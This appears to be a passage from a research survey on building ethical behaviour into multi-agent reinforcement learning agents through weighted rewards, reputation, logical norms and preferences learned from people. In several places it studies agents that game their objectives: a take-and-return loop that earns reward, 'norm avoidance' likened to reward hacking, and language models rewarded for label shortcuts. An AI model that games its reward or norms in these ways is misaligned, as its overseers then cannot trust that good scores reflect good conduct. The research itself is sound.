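The error comes from training on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating always produces the larger total. A model that maximises the total and one that always picks the first action therefore behave identically and earn the same reward. The model learned to pick the first action, a rule that happened to produce the result the designer rewarded. The deontological model's success in Defective Coordination deserves caution for a related reason. Its rule forbids answering the first action with the second, but in that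 game the second action is the one that can benefit everybody, so keeping the rule had no moral point.

Further tests suggest that the models had partly learned the action labels and their positions in the payoff table. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original labels, the selfish model kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperation, and so looked highly moral. When they reversed both the rows and the columns of the table, the selfish model again looked more cooperative than the moral ones. The models performed well when the payoffs were described in sentences. When a prompt omitted the payoffs, their choices moved closer to random but still leaned in the trained direction.

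Other studies change the training or the test. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) computes the best choices for a selfish agent and a moral agent, then trains GPT-4o to imitate them, with no reward for its own attempts. *MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on written dilemmas. Deontological training raised a model's score for deontological choices on unfamiliar dilemmas from 0.207 to 0.657, but virtue ethics was harder to teach. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), every language model tested cooperated less in a Prisoner's Dilemma than in a public goods game, where an agent can contribute part of what it has. Good judgement about a written dilemma is weak evidence of how a model will act when cooperating lowers its payoff and its partner is selfish.

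Tennant and colleagues point out that rewarding rules requires less information in practice than rewarding results. Their deontological reward requires remembering one previous move, while their utilitarian reward requires knowing the opponent's payoff or estimating it, as Mohamed and colleagues' agents learned to do from their own experience.

### One agent without the ethical reward

The ethical weight guarantees that an agent has an ethical policy that is best whatever the others do, but only if that agent receives the ethical reward. Agents without the ethical reward may still behave selfishly, and an agent that keeps behaving ethically beside them can lose individual reward.

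The Prisoner's Dilemma of Leibo and colleagues shows the difference. With a penalty of 1 for defecting and a weight of 1.1, cooperation was dominant and both agents earned 3. If the penalty is removed from one agent, that agent defects. The other still cooperates, because against a defector it earns 0 by cooperating and 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 by defecting. The selfish agent then gets 4 and the ethical one gets 0, less than the 1 it would have earned if neither had the penalty. The ethical agent is so easy to exploit because cooperation is its dominant strategy, so it cooperates whatever the other agent does.

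In the Ethical Gathering Game, the outcome depends a lot on which agent is selfish. No published experiment has tested this, so apart from the survival rate in the next paragraph, what follows is reasoning from the rules.

If the efficient agent lacks the ethical reward, it never donates, because it loses 1 by donating and gets nothing back. The less efficient agent is willing to follow the norm, but it has little to donate and no donations to take. The outcome should resemble what Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues reported for two selfish agents, which both survived in only 40% of games.

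If the less efficient agent lacks it, the 2023 rules limit the harm. That agent takes apples from the box while it is in need, as the designers intended. Once it has ten, taking another from the box earns it nothing, so it has no direct reason to take more. It will not donate its own surplus, but the more efficient agent can fill the box alone.

Donors are more exposed to selfish agents under the 2024 rules, because an apple taken from the box also earns 1. A selfish agent therefore gains by emptying the box, however many apples it already has. At the ethical weight of 2.6, the donor still gains 0.82 each time it replaces an apple. After ten rounds, the donor has lost 10 in individual reward and the selfish agent has gained 10. Yet the donor's ethical return, which a designer would use to monitor ethical behaviour, has risen by 7.

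A third agent that is really in need would suffer most. Suppose it needs ten apples and can get them only from the box, where a donor adds one every five steps. If no other agent takes from the box, it reaches its threshold in about 50 steps. If a selfish agent competes for every apple and each of them wins half the time, it needs about 100 steps. The selfish agent gains about 10 apples, while the needy agent loses 1 unit of reward per step for 50 more steps.

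The ethical agents themselves may also need a higher weight beside a selfish neighbour, because the researchers calculated theirs with everyone else behaving ethically.

A designer could make the box block withdrawals by agents that have enough. This restriction would apply even to selfish agents, which are unaffected by a reward they never receive. It would stop the looting, but it would not make selfish agents give.

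### Gifts without a moral bonus

Could selfish agents learn to give by themselves? Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a gift action to Harvest, the game in which apples stop growing back if agents strip an area bare. Ten agents could fire one beam that removed others from the game for 25 steps, and another that split a reward of 1 among the agents in range. The researchers compared three ways of paying for gifts:

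- **Zero-sum:** the giver loses whatever it gives.
- **Fixed budget:** each agent has 40 to give away per game and cannot keep any of it.
- **Replenishable budget:** an agent earns 1 to give away for every two apples it collects.

Agents without gifts overharvested for a long period before they recovered, as did those with either kind of budget, between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500. Zero-sum agents had only a brief dip and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes sooner.

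Generosity explains little of this. Agents acted at random early in training, so they sometimes gave rewards away by accident, and under the zero-sum rule each accidental gift lowered their own reward by 1 if anyone was in range. Lupu and Precup think that agents learned to remove their neighbours from the game partly to avoid these losses. The agents became accurate with the removal beam early, and could use it to limit the harvest when apples ran short. Lupu and Precup also found signs that gifts encouraged some restraint for a while, because zero-sum agents turned greedy more slowly than the rest when both beams were switched off. But they still turned greedy eventually, and giving faded out under all three rules.

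Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove that zero-sum giving cannot last in a game that agents play once. With N agents, an agent's payoff becomes

game payoff − own gift + (sum of the others' gifts) / (N − 1)

An agent raises this total by cutting its gift to zero, whatever the others do. So nobody gives in equilibrium, and the agents play one of the original game's equilibria.

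Gifts can still affect which equilibrium they reach. In this paper's Stag Hunt, hunting together earns 2 each, foraging earns 1, and hunting alone costs 2, 6 or 10. When it costs 6, hunting is worthwhile only if the partner hunts more than seven times in eight. Agents could also make a gift of 10. These are the shares of 1,024 training runs in which they learned to hunt together:

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
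|---|---|---|
| **Hunting alone costs 2** | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| **Hunting alone costs 6** | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| **Hunting alone costs 10** | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| **Costs 6, three players** | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| **Costs 6, four players** | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| **Costs 6, repeated for ten rounds** | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped when hunting was risky, but about four runs in five still failed, and the benefit shrank with more players. When the risk was low, gifts slightly reduced success, perhaps because the extra actions made exploration harder.

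Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to gifts offsetting the danger of hunting alone. In a game played once, this cannot be right as it stands, because the recipient gets the gift whatever it chose, which raises the payoffs of hunting and foraging equally. The paper's mathematical model suggests a different explanation. An agent that loses 10 by making a gift lowers its own average payoff. Its other actions then look better by comparison, and the learning rule most strengthens whichever of them the agent already uses most. An agent that leans towards hunting can therefore move further towards it even when foraging would give a higher payoff. If that is the mechanism, the agents benefit from the reward they lose on mistaken gifts, without having learned to be generous.

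Researchers still use these rules. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) includes zero-sum and fixed-budget gifts. It separates the decision to give from the decision to move, so an agent can do both in the same step.

Giving lasts among selfish agents only if the giver gets something in return. Lupu and Precup take two conditions for this from research on animals. Agents need many chances to help one another, and they need to be able to recognise those that accept help and never return it. Their agents had plenty of chances but all looked alike. Recognising individuals would have required each agent to learn a separate policy towards every other agent, which becomes impractical in a large group.

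### Reputation

A reputation is cheaper to keep track of, because an agent only needs to know whether its partner is in good standing. Economists and biologists study this in the *donation game*, in which one agent can pay a cost to give another a larger benefit. With *indirect reciprocity*, the reward for giving comes later and from somebody else, who has learned of the giver's good reputation. If giving costs 1 and receiving is worth 3, a gift pays for itself when it raises the chance of one later gift by more than a third. (The numbers are an illustration.)

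This also requires a rule for judging others. *Stern-Judging* gives a good reputation to agents that help those in good standing and refuse those in bad standing, and a bad reputation to agents that do the opposite. This gives agents a reason to refuse a defector, which the deontological reward above did not. The incentive comes from how others will behave, so it also works on an agent with no moral reward.

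In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) tested such rules on Q-learning agents divided into two groups. Stern-Judging sustained both cooperation and fairness, but some other rules for judging behaviour within and between the groups led to unfair outcomes. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos note that agents struggle to learn costly cooperation independently, and that earlier successes with reputation came from uniform, idealised populations. Chiva Gil's doctoral project, *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also identifies large and diverse populations as an open challenge.

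Reputation would be hard to use in the Ethical Gathering Game. The donation box is anonymous, so a recipient cannot tell who gave an apple, and agents would need a public record of gifts and withdrawals. The agents also differ in ability, and a slow gatherer that never has a surplus never gives. A rule that judged agents only by their gifts would put it in bad standing and cut off the help it needs, so the record would also have to show how many apples each agent held when it declined to give. Even then, an efficient agent might gain little from good standing, since it rarely needs anything from the box.

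## What a single weighted sum cannot express

A reputation depends on what an agent did earlier. The combined reward R₀ + w·Rₑ depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot reflect a reputation unless the state records it. Other moral requirements are also hard to express as a weighted sum. Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw in rewards themselves or only in how designers describe the state and the goal.

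### A balanced policy that no weight selects

Suppose an agent has three policies to choose from (the numbers are an illustration):

| | Individual return | Ethical return | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only gather** | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Do some of both** | 4 | 4 | 4 + 4w |
| **Only give** | 0 | 10 | 10w |

The balanced policy beats the first only if w is above 1.5, and it beats the last only if w is below 0.67. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the weighted sum never ranks the balanced policy first. A designer might well prefer that policy, and maximin would rank it first because its lower score is 4, while the lower score of each other policy is 0.

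On a graph of the two returns, the balanced policy lies below the straight line that joins the other two. A weighted sum can select only policies on the convex hull, the outer boundary of the plotted policies, so no weight selects the balanced one. If it scored 6 on both returns, it would lie above the line, and any weight between 0.67 and 1.5 would select it.

Tossing a coin between the two extreme policies would average 5 on each objective, which is better than 4 on each, but every game would still end with 10 on one objective and 0 on the other. The weighted sum doesn't favour the coin toss either, because at a weight of 1 the toss ties with both extremes.

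The researchers who developed ethical embedding acknowledge this limit but argue that it does not affect their method. They define ethical policies as those with the highest possible ethical return. Such policies are optimal when the individual reward has zero weight, so they must lie on the convex hull. In the table, the ethical policy is "only give", and any weight above 1 is enough to make it optimal.

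This is correct, but it depends on their definition. If morality requires less than the maximum, as in Singer's compromise of giving about 10% of one's income, the balanced policy may be the right one. A designer could then stop adding the bonus once an agent has given its share, but the state would have to include how much the agent has given.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank policies by their returns on several objectives. They prove that if a single reward based on the current state and action reproduces such a ranking, then a weighted sum of the objectives does too. Maximin, lexicographic priority and minimum standards therefore cannot be written as one such reward, except in special cases, such as when the same objective always has the lowest score.

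The result concerns the ranking of all policies. Making a single policy optimal is much easier. If the policy always picks the same action in a given state, a designer can give a reward of 1 for those actions and 0 for all others. But the designer would have to know the right policy in advance, which would make learning unnecessary.

Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy. A weight can put the right policy first and still rank the flawed ones badly:

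| | Individual return | Ethical return | Weighted return at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best policy** | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Flawed policy A** | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| **Flawed policy B** | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A learner that misses the best policy would settle for A, although B is far more ethical. Any weight above 2 would rank B above A. But agents can also choose actions at random, so whatever the weight, some pairs of policies will have ethical returns so close together that the weight is too low to rank the more ethical policy higher.

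### Every violation has a price

An ethical weight works like an exchange rate. At the weight of 2.6 computed for the five-apple box, taking an apple without need costs an agent 2.6 in individual reward. In the published game, the apple is never worth that much. Suppose, though, that the box sometimes contained a more valuable apple. This is what an agent would gain or lose by taking it without need:

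| Value of the apple | w = 2.6 | w = 10 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | −1.6 | −9 | −99 |
| **5** | 2.4 | −5 | −95 |
| **50** | 47.4 | 40 | −50 |

For any weight on the norm term, a large enough gain makes violating the norm worthwhile. The proof that a sufficient weight exists avoids this problem because it covers a finite game with fixed rewards, where the gain from a violation has a maximum.

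A designer who knows the limits on individual rewards can calculate a safe weight without solving the game. Under the 2023 rules, an agent's individual reward at any step lies between −2 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, no decision can therefore change its individual return by more than 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Any weight above 15 would deter every avoidable violation, as long as violations do not make later bonuses possible. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight would have to be above 300. A designer cannot calculate a safe weight this way for a trading platform where profits have no known upper limit.

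The weight also puts a price on risk. Suppose an agent can accept a gamble that brings either ten apples with no violation or one violation and no apples. Its alternative is to do nothing and get 0. It should accept the gamble as long as the chance of a violation is below 10/(10 + w):

| Ethical weight | Highest acceptable chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| **2.6** | 79% |
| **100** | 9% |
| **1,000** | 1% |

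A weighted sum relies on an assumption that decision theorists call *continuity*. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain that if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, there must be odds at which a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Someone who thinks that no number of apples justifies any risk of a violation would accept no such odds, so no finite weight represents that view.

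Strict priority for ethics is not obviously right. Most people would break a speed limit to get a dying passenger to hospital, and an agent with strict priority for ethics would give up its whole harvest to make a trivial violation one in a billion less likely. For minor norms, it seems reasonable to let the agent weigh violations against other rewards. It is harder to defend setting the weight by a calculation about something else. Ethical embedding looks for the smallest weight that works in the training game, so if the stakes later rise, a violation becomes worthwhile to the agent sooner than it would under a larger weight.

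### Whose turn it is

Suppose a server has one apple to give away each morning, either to Ann or to Ben, and the fair policy is to alternate. The state looks the same every morning. If giving the apple to one of them earns the server more reward, its best policy is to always choose that person. If both choices earn the same, alternating is no better than always choosing Ann. So no reward based only on that state and who gets the apple can make alternating the single best policy.

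Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, argue that fairness over time often depends on history in this way. They compare two plans for sending 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First plan** | 20,000 to A | 20,000 to A | 20,000 to B | 20,000 to B |
| **Second plan** | 10,000 to each | 10,000 to each | 10,000 to each | 10,000 to each |

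Both countries end up with 40,000, but country B has nothing for two months under the first plan. Whether that counts as unfair depends on when somebody checks. Alamdari and colleagues therefore distinguish fairness at the end, at regular intervals, at every step, and after certain events, such as every millionth dose.

The usual reply is that a designer can add memory to the state. For Ann and Ben, the state need only record who had the last apple. The Ethical Gathering Game already has some of this memory, because its state includes how many apples each agent holds, and the norm against taking depends on that number. The state does not record who donated, so a norm of gratitude would need a larger one.

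Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough when the measure of how well each person has done takes finitely many values and a machine with finitely many internal states can keep track of it. A record of whose turn it is meets this condition, but a running total in an endless game does not, because it can grow without limit.

Even a finite memory can be very large. In one experiment, a shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps and gives it to one of five customers, wasting it if that customer is not at the counter. There are about 97 million possible records of how many doughnuts each customer has received (calculated from the set-up). A learner that treated each record separately would visit very few of them.

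The FairQCM algorithm learns more from each experience. When the shop gives Ann a doughnut and she already has three, the algorithm also computes what would have happened if she had had none, or ten, and learns from those cases too. It can do this because the rule for updating the memory is known. FairQCM achieved a higher Nash welfare than the other learners in the doughnut shop. It also did best in a simulated bank that had to lend equally to two groups while making a 10% profit. A network that learned what to remember did better than some of the hand-designed memories.

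A different way to save memory is to let the past fade. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, update each person's record at every step like this:

new record = γₚ × old record + latest benefit

This record resembles the fading totals that Hughes and colleagues gave their inequity-averse agents. With γₚ = 1, it is the sum of all benefits so far, and with γₚ = 0, it contains only the latest benefit. For values in between, it cannot exceed the largest possible benefit divided by 1 − γₚ, however long the game lasts.

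Kumar and Yeoh tested this with a program that gave two items at each step to two of ten people. Two of the ten always valued the items highly, so a program that maximised total benefit would have kept choosing them. Learners with full totals shared fairly in games of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they did no better than learners with no memory, while learners with fading records could still share fairly. A decay factor of 0.99 worked well for both fairness measures, the Nash product and the smallest share. A factor of 0.9, equivalent to remembering about ten steps, was enough only for the Nash product.

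The researchers blame the growing number of possible totals. That may not be the whole explanation, because their learner was a neural network, which does not store a separate entry for each total. Each learner trained for a million steps, so it played only 100 games when each game lasted 10,000 steps. Networks also often learn badly when their inputs grow very large. Dividing each total by the elapsed time would keep the inputs small, but Kumar and Yeoh point out that the state would then have to include the elapsed time.

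Fading also changes what counts as fair. In one of the paper's examples, Alice receives everything for ten steps before Bob arrives. If past benefits count in full, Bob then gets everything until he catches up, which may be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from him. Fading records let her share again sooner, but they would do the same if she had shut Bob out on purpose. With γₚ = 0.9, a benefit from 22 steps ago counts for only about a tenth as much, so people who were deprived long ago have almost no claim left.

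### After a norm has been broken

Some norms apply only after someone has broken another norm. Logicians call them *contrary-to-duty obligations*. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm, whose classification of acts is the basis for the penalty and the bonus, gave the standard example in 1963. A man ought to go to help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, but if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them.

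A similar norm for the gathering game would require an agent that has taken an apple it did not need to put it back. The published reward does not include this norm. An agent loses 1, before weighting, for taking the apple and nothing more for keeping it. If it puts the apple back, it earns 0.7, the same as for a generous gift, although it is only returning what it should not have taken. Raising the bonus to encourage returns could give agents a net gain in reward from the take-and-return loop described earlier.

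Penalties can work better if the state includes some memory. Suppose it records that an agent owes the box an apple, and the agent loses a further 0.5, before weighting, for every step on which it fails to repay. Repaying ends the debt but earns no bonus. At a weight of 2.6 and a discount factor of 0.8, an agent that never repays loses 1.3 per step, for a discounted total of 6.5, whereas one that repays at once loses 1, so the agent repays. It also has no reason to take an apple in the first place, because it would lose 2.6 + 0.8 = 3.4 by taking one and returning it at the next step.

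The designer now has an extra entry in the state for each agent, and has to decide how serious an unpaid debt is compared with the original violation. A longer chain of norms, such as one that requires an apology for repaying late, would need more entries and more of these decisions.

An agent that has learned never to take apples without need will rarely be in debt, so it gets little practice at repaying during training. Two such agents earn the same return, even if only one would repay after an accident. A designer could provide that practice by starting some training games with an agent already in debt.

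### Can a reward express every goal?

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. If it is true, every moral norm that states a goal can be written as a reward.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this claim for rewards that do not depend on history. They considered three ways to state a task: listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, and ranking the sequences of states and actions that policies produce. For each, they found tasks that no such reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward in a given environment or establish that none exists.

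One of their counterexamples has the same structure as the norm about repaying. The only acceptable policy takes a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. Another policy differs only in that state, so both earn the same return, and no reward can rank one above the other.

In another counterexample, what is right in one state depends on what the agent does elsewhere. The same difficulty arises with equal treatment. Suppose an agent serves two neighbours in turn and may give each a large or a small portion. It is acceptable to give both large portions or both small ones, but not to treat them differently. If the reward for each portion depends only on its size and on who gets it, then:

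(large to Ann + large to Ben) + (small to Ann + small to Ben) = (large to Ann + small to Ben) + (small to Ann + large to Ben)

The two equal divisions have the same total reward as the two unequal ones, so the equal divisions cannot each have a higher reward than either unequal one. Discounting Ben's portion does not change this. The designer can solve the problem by recording in the state which portion Ann received.

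In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate argue that rewards cannot express three classes of tasks. The first class contains tasks with several objectives, such as maximin.

The second contains tasks that call for caution. An agent might reasonably prefer 5 apples for certain to an even chance of 11 or none, especially if it needs 5 to survive, but an agent that maximises expected reward takes the gamble because it is worth 5.5 apples on average. Economists represent caution by transforming the total so that each extra apple counts for less. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that no reward based on states and actions can reproduce this transformation in general when the discount factor is at least 0.5. A new reward that ranks all possible sequences in the same order can only rescale the original totals or shift them by a constant.

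The third class consists of *modal* tasks, which concern what could happen. The paper's example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point, whether or not the agent ever does. A norm against leaving a neighbour without any way to recover would be similar. In a known environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and write a reward accordingly. But no single reward expresses the task in every environment, so the designer would have to write a new one whenever the environment changed.

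Bowling and colleagues respond to Abel and colleagues by working out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a reward can represent it if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

- **Completeness:** any two options can be compared.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
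- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** there is always a break-even gamble.
- **Temporal indifference:** putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a discount factor that depends only on that event.

Strict priority fails because it violates the theorem's continuity axiom. Alternating between Ann and Ben violates temporal indifference, because who should get the next apple depends on who had the last one. Alternating satisfies that axiom once the agent's experience includes a record of whose turn it is. Bowling and colleagues treat equal-treatment counterexamples in the same way.

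They reject the counterexample about the unreached state because, in their view, two policies that lead to exactly the same histories are equally good ways of pursuing a goal. That is persuasive if only results in that environment matter, but less so as an account of moral character, since people care whether someone who has never stolen would make amends after stealing. How an agent would act in unreached states also matters in practice if it is trained in one environment and later works in another, where accidents happen.

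These theorems do not contradict one another, despite the title *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. Bowling and colleagues let designers enlarge the state and exclude goals that break the axioms, while Skalse and Abate hold the state fixed and count those goals as genuine. How a designer can encode a norm depends on which axiom it breaks. More memory may be enough if the norm breaks temporal indifference, but if it breaks continuity or independence, the agent needs something other than a single reward.

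### Separate objectives and limits

One option is to keep several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, which a single reward cannot always do. The learner then needs a rule for using the separate rewards.

Lexicographic learning gives ethics strict priority, so no individual gain can outweigh a violation. In the donation game, it produced almost the same behaviour as a weighted reward. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found no existing version for several agents. The method also does not select the balanced policy in the first table, because an agent that puts ethics first chooses "only give". With several moral values, the designer has to rank them all, and the lower ones only break ties. Learned estimates almost never tie exactly, so a practical algorithm has to treat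 small differences as ties. An agent may then give up a small amount of ethical return for even a slight individual gain.

A constraint instead has the agent maximise its individual return among the policies that meet a minimum ethical standard. If that standard is an ethical return of at least 4, the agent chooses the balanced policy from the first table, which no weight could select. If the agent may choose between policies at random for each game, it gets a higher individual return by only gathering in 60% of games and only giving in the rest. Its individual return then averages 6 and its ethical return averages 4, so it meets the standard on average but not in most games.

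Limits on averages also let good behaviour in one place pay for bad behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a designer allows at most one violation per game on average:

| | Apples | Violations | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| **B** | 10 | 2 | No |
| **Half A, half doing nothing** | 2.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| **Half B, half doing nothing** | 5 | 1 | Yes |

A is better than B because B exceeds the limit. But if the agent does nothing in half of its games, B becomes the better choice for the other half. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals violate independence. In moral terms, the agent earns permission to break the norm by behaving well at other times, which few people would accept for a serious wrong. A limit on each game would prevent this, but the agent would have to remember how many violations it had committed.

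### Logic in place of an ethical reward

Designers can also write norms as logical formulas. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The reward describes only the agent's task, and a formula describes what the agent must do or avoid while doing it. In the gathering game, a formula might require that, with a probability of at least 0.99, an agent never takes from the box while it has enough.

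Makarova and Abbas describe a robot that reminds an elderly person to take medication, helps with the shower and makes breakfast. A reward for finishing quickly might lead it to do these in the wrong order. On most days breakfast should follow the shower, medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. Makarova and Abbas think it would be hard to capture this balance of duties and permissions in a reward.

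Once an agent's policy is fixed, the environment has a fixed probability of moving from each state to any other, so a program can check whether the formula holds. The algorithm improves the policy in steps, as standard methods do, but each step must also satisfy the formula. Makarova and Abbas prove that the algorithm reaches a *local* optimum, so a quite different policy might satisfy the norm and perform the task better. They illustrate the algorithm on small sample problems.

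The method does not yet handle conflicts between norms. It also treats other agents as part of the environment's randomness, which is a serious limitation for donation games. If the other agents are still learning, the probabilities change, and a policy that satisfied the formula may later violate it.

Formulas are also less informative than rewards in one respect, because a policy either satisfies a formula or does not. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves this for a related logic, linear temporal logic. In an environment without chance, a formula in this logic can only sort deterministic policies into two groups, so it cannot rank three policies from best to worst. An ordinary reward can, though it cannot express some goals that the logic can. If an agent could not fully comply with such a formula, the formula would not show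 which failure is least bad.

### A supervisor that argues about norms

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, Alcaraz (2026) uses a separate program to judge the learner's actions. The learner corresponds to Pinocchio, the puppet in Carlo Collodi's story who pursues his own aims while a cricket advises him on right and wrong. A set of advisers representing different stakeholders corresponds to the cricket.

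The advisers use *formal argumentation*, in which arguments can attack and defeat one another. A norm such as "do not speed" applies unless an argument defeats it in the current situation, and another argument can defeat that one and restore the norm. In a hypothetical example, a medical emergency might suspend the speed limit, and the arrival of an ambulance might restore it. A judge reports violations to the agent as it learns. Alcaraz tested the system in several versions of a simulated taxi task, tracking the reward and the number of violations during training.

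This suits norms with exceptions better than a fixed table of penalties does, and people can inspect the arguments behind a judgement. A designer could state a repayment norm directly, as a rule that applies once an agent has taken an apple it did not need. The agent must still learn how to comply, and the state must still record the debt.

The main drawback is that somebody has to write down the norms, their exceptions, and the exceptions to those exceptions, often by hand. To reduce this work, Alcaraz developed an algorithm that extracts such arguments from data.

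Explicit norms also let agents cheat in a new way, which Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*. It resembles reward hacking, except that the agent games the norms. An agent can do this by creating the conditions for an exception, as in the loop described earlier, where an agent at the survival threshold gives an apple away and may then take one back. The thesis defines the problem and tests ways to reduce it, in scenarios that distinguish an agent that defeats a norm itself from one that benefits when something else does. To make that distinction in the gathering game, the supervisor would need information about why an agent is short of apples as well as how many it has.

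## Where the moral content comes from and whether reward can carry reasons

Someone must define good conduct before a program can judge an agent by rewards or norms. Ethical embedding finds a weight for whatever ethical reward a designer supplies, right or wrong. Its developers acknowledge this and want an ethics expert to oversee the choice of reward.

Suppose a designer thinks it shameful to accept charity and replaces the published ethical reward with a penalty for taking apples while in need. (This example is not from the papers.) By the bound worked out earlier, any weight above 15 would deter needy agents from using the box. They would go without and still receive the maximum ethical return.

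The question of who should supply the moral content is easily confused with whether a reward is a suitable way to give it to an agent. The second question would remain even if everyone agreed on the content.

### Whose ethics, and how researchers test it

Most of the research that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed leaves open whose moral views the agents should follow. Where the reviewers could tell, four papers left the choice to the designer, three to an expert who demonstrates good behaviour, and two to the program's user. Letting users decide shifts responsibility onto them, and too many settings can make a program awkward to use.

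It is also not always clear which moral theory an agent follows. The review classifies a paper as deontological if it encodes rules or norms, and otherwise defaults to consequentialist (judging actions by their results). Four papers on the garbage game, all by one team, are split evenly between the two. Readers can therefore infer little from the labels about what an agent will do.

Tests would reveal more if they covered other kinds of moral problem, since many teams use only fair-sharing problems. These range from foraging games in which agents can share or steal to the distribution of water among communities. Researchers usually measure whether the community can support all its members, for example by the survival rate in the Ethical Gathering Game. A good result on such a measure is not evidence that agents would be honest or respect consent.

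Another common test has an agent avoid forbidden squares on a grid, and Vishwanath and colleagues often found it hard to see what was specifically ethical about it. In another example, a robot chef learned to cook what its owner likes. Vishwanath and colleagues warn against "anecdotal ethics", methods built around their developers' moral sensitivities, and ask researchers to state their ethical assumptions. Comparing ethical agents systematically remains an open problem.

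### Learning the numbers from people

A designer could have people judge examples of behaviour and let a program work out the rewards, instead of picking numbers such as −1 and 0.7. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method first learns a reward function for each value, then learns how much weight a particular agent gives to each.

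Their running example is a driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts double, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway. The driver takes the motorway, although it is slower and efficiency matters more.

In the first stage, experts compare two recorded sequences of behaviour with respect to one value and state how strongly they favour one over the other:

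y = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B))

Here A and B are the total rewards of the two sequences for that value, and y = 0.5 means a tie. The program adjusts its reward function until it reproduces the experts' answers. Demonstrations of the best behaviour would not be enough, because someone who always picks the first of three options never shows which of the other two is worse.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen sequences can determine it. The ethical reward in the gathering game has two features, forbidden takings and praiseworthy gifts, so three games could be enough: one with a single forbidden taking, one with a single gift, and one with neither. This application is a calculation from their theorem and assumes no discounting. If experts favour the uneventful game over the one with the taking with y = 0.73,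 and the one with the gift over the uneventful game with y = 0.67, the program recovers a penalty of 1 and a bonus of 0.7.

People rarely have such exact opinions, so the researchers suggest asking for ratings on a scale and using the difference between two ratings as the difference in reward. Someone who rates the three games 2, 3 and 5 sets the penalty at 1 and the bonus at 2. With those numbers, an agent with exactly k apples would profit from taking an apple and giving it back at any ethical weight above about 1.33, so how someone uses a five-point scale could determine whether agents learn to cheat.

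In the second stage, the program adjusts the weights until a simulated agent using them takes each action in each state as often as the observed agent does.

The researchers tested both stages in two simulations. In one, a firefighter balances professionalism against saving as many lives as possible. The learned reward functions ranked about 99% of new pairs of sequences correctly, and the second stage recovered the weights to within about 0.002. In the other, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network. There the learned reward functions ranked every pair correctly, but the weights were sometimes wrong:

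| True weights: sustainability, comfort, efficiency | Recovered weights | Pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **0, 0.33, 0.67** | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
| **0.67, 0.33, 0** | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |
| **0.33, 0.33, 0.33** | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98% |

The driver in the first row gives sustainability no weight, but the program estimates a positive weight. Fast roads also save fuel in this simulation, so several sets of weights lead to the same choice of route. The error would matter if saving fuel meant a slower trip. The driver would refuse a hypothetical road that saved 4 units of fuel cost but added 1 unit of travel time, because the driver's total would fall by 0.67. The estimated weights predict that the driver would accept, for a gain of about 0.14.

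These experiments test whether the method can recover rewards that the researchers wrote themselves. The researchers generated the comparisons from those rewards and, in the second stage, gave the program the exact frequencies of each agent's actions instead of a limited set of observations. The method also assumes a list of relevant values, a shared understanding of what each one means, and agents that combine them in a weighted sum. It needs experts too, so the choice of moral content shifts to whoever picks the values and the experts.

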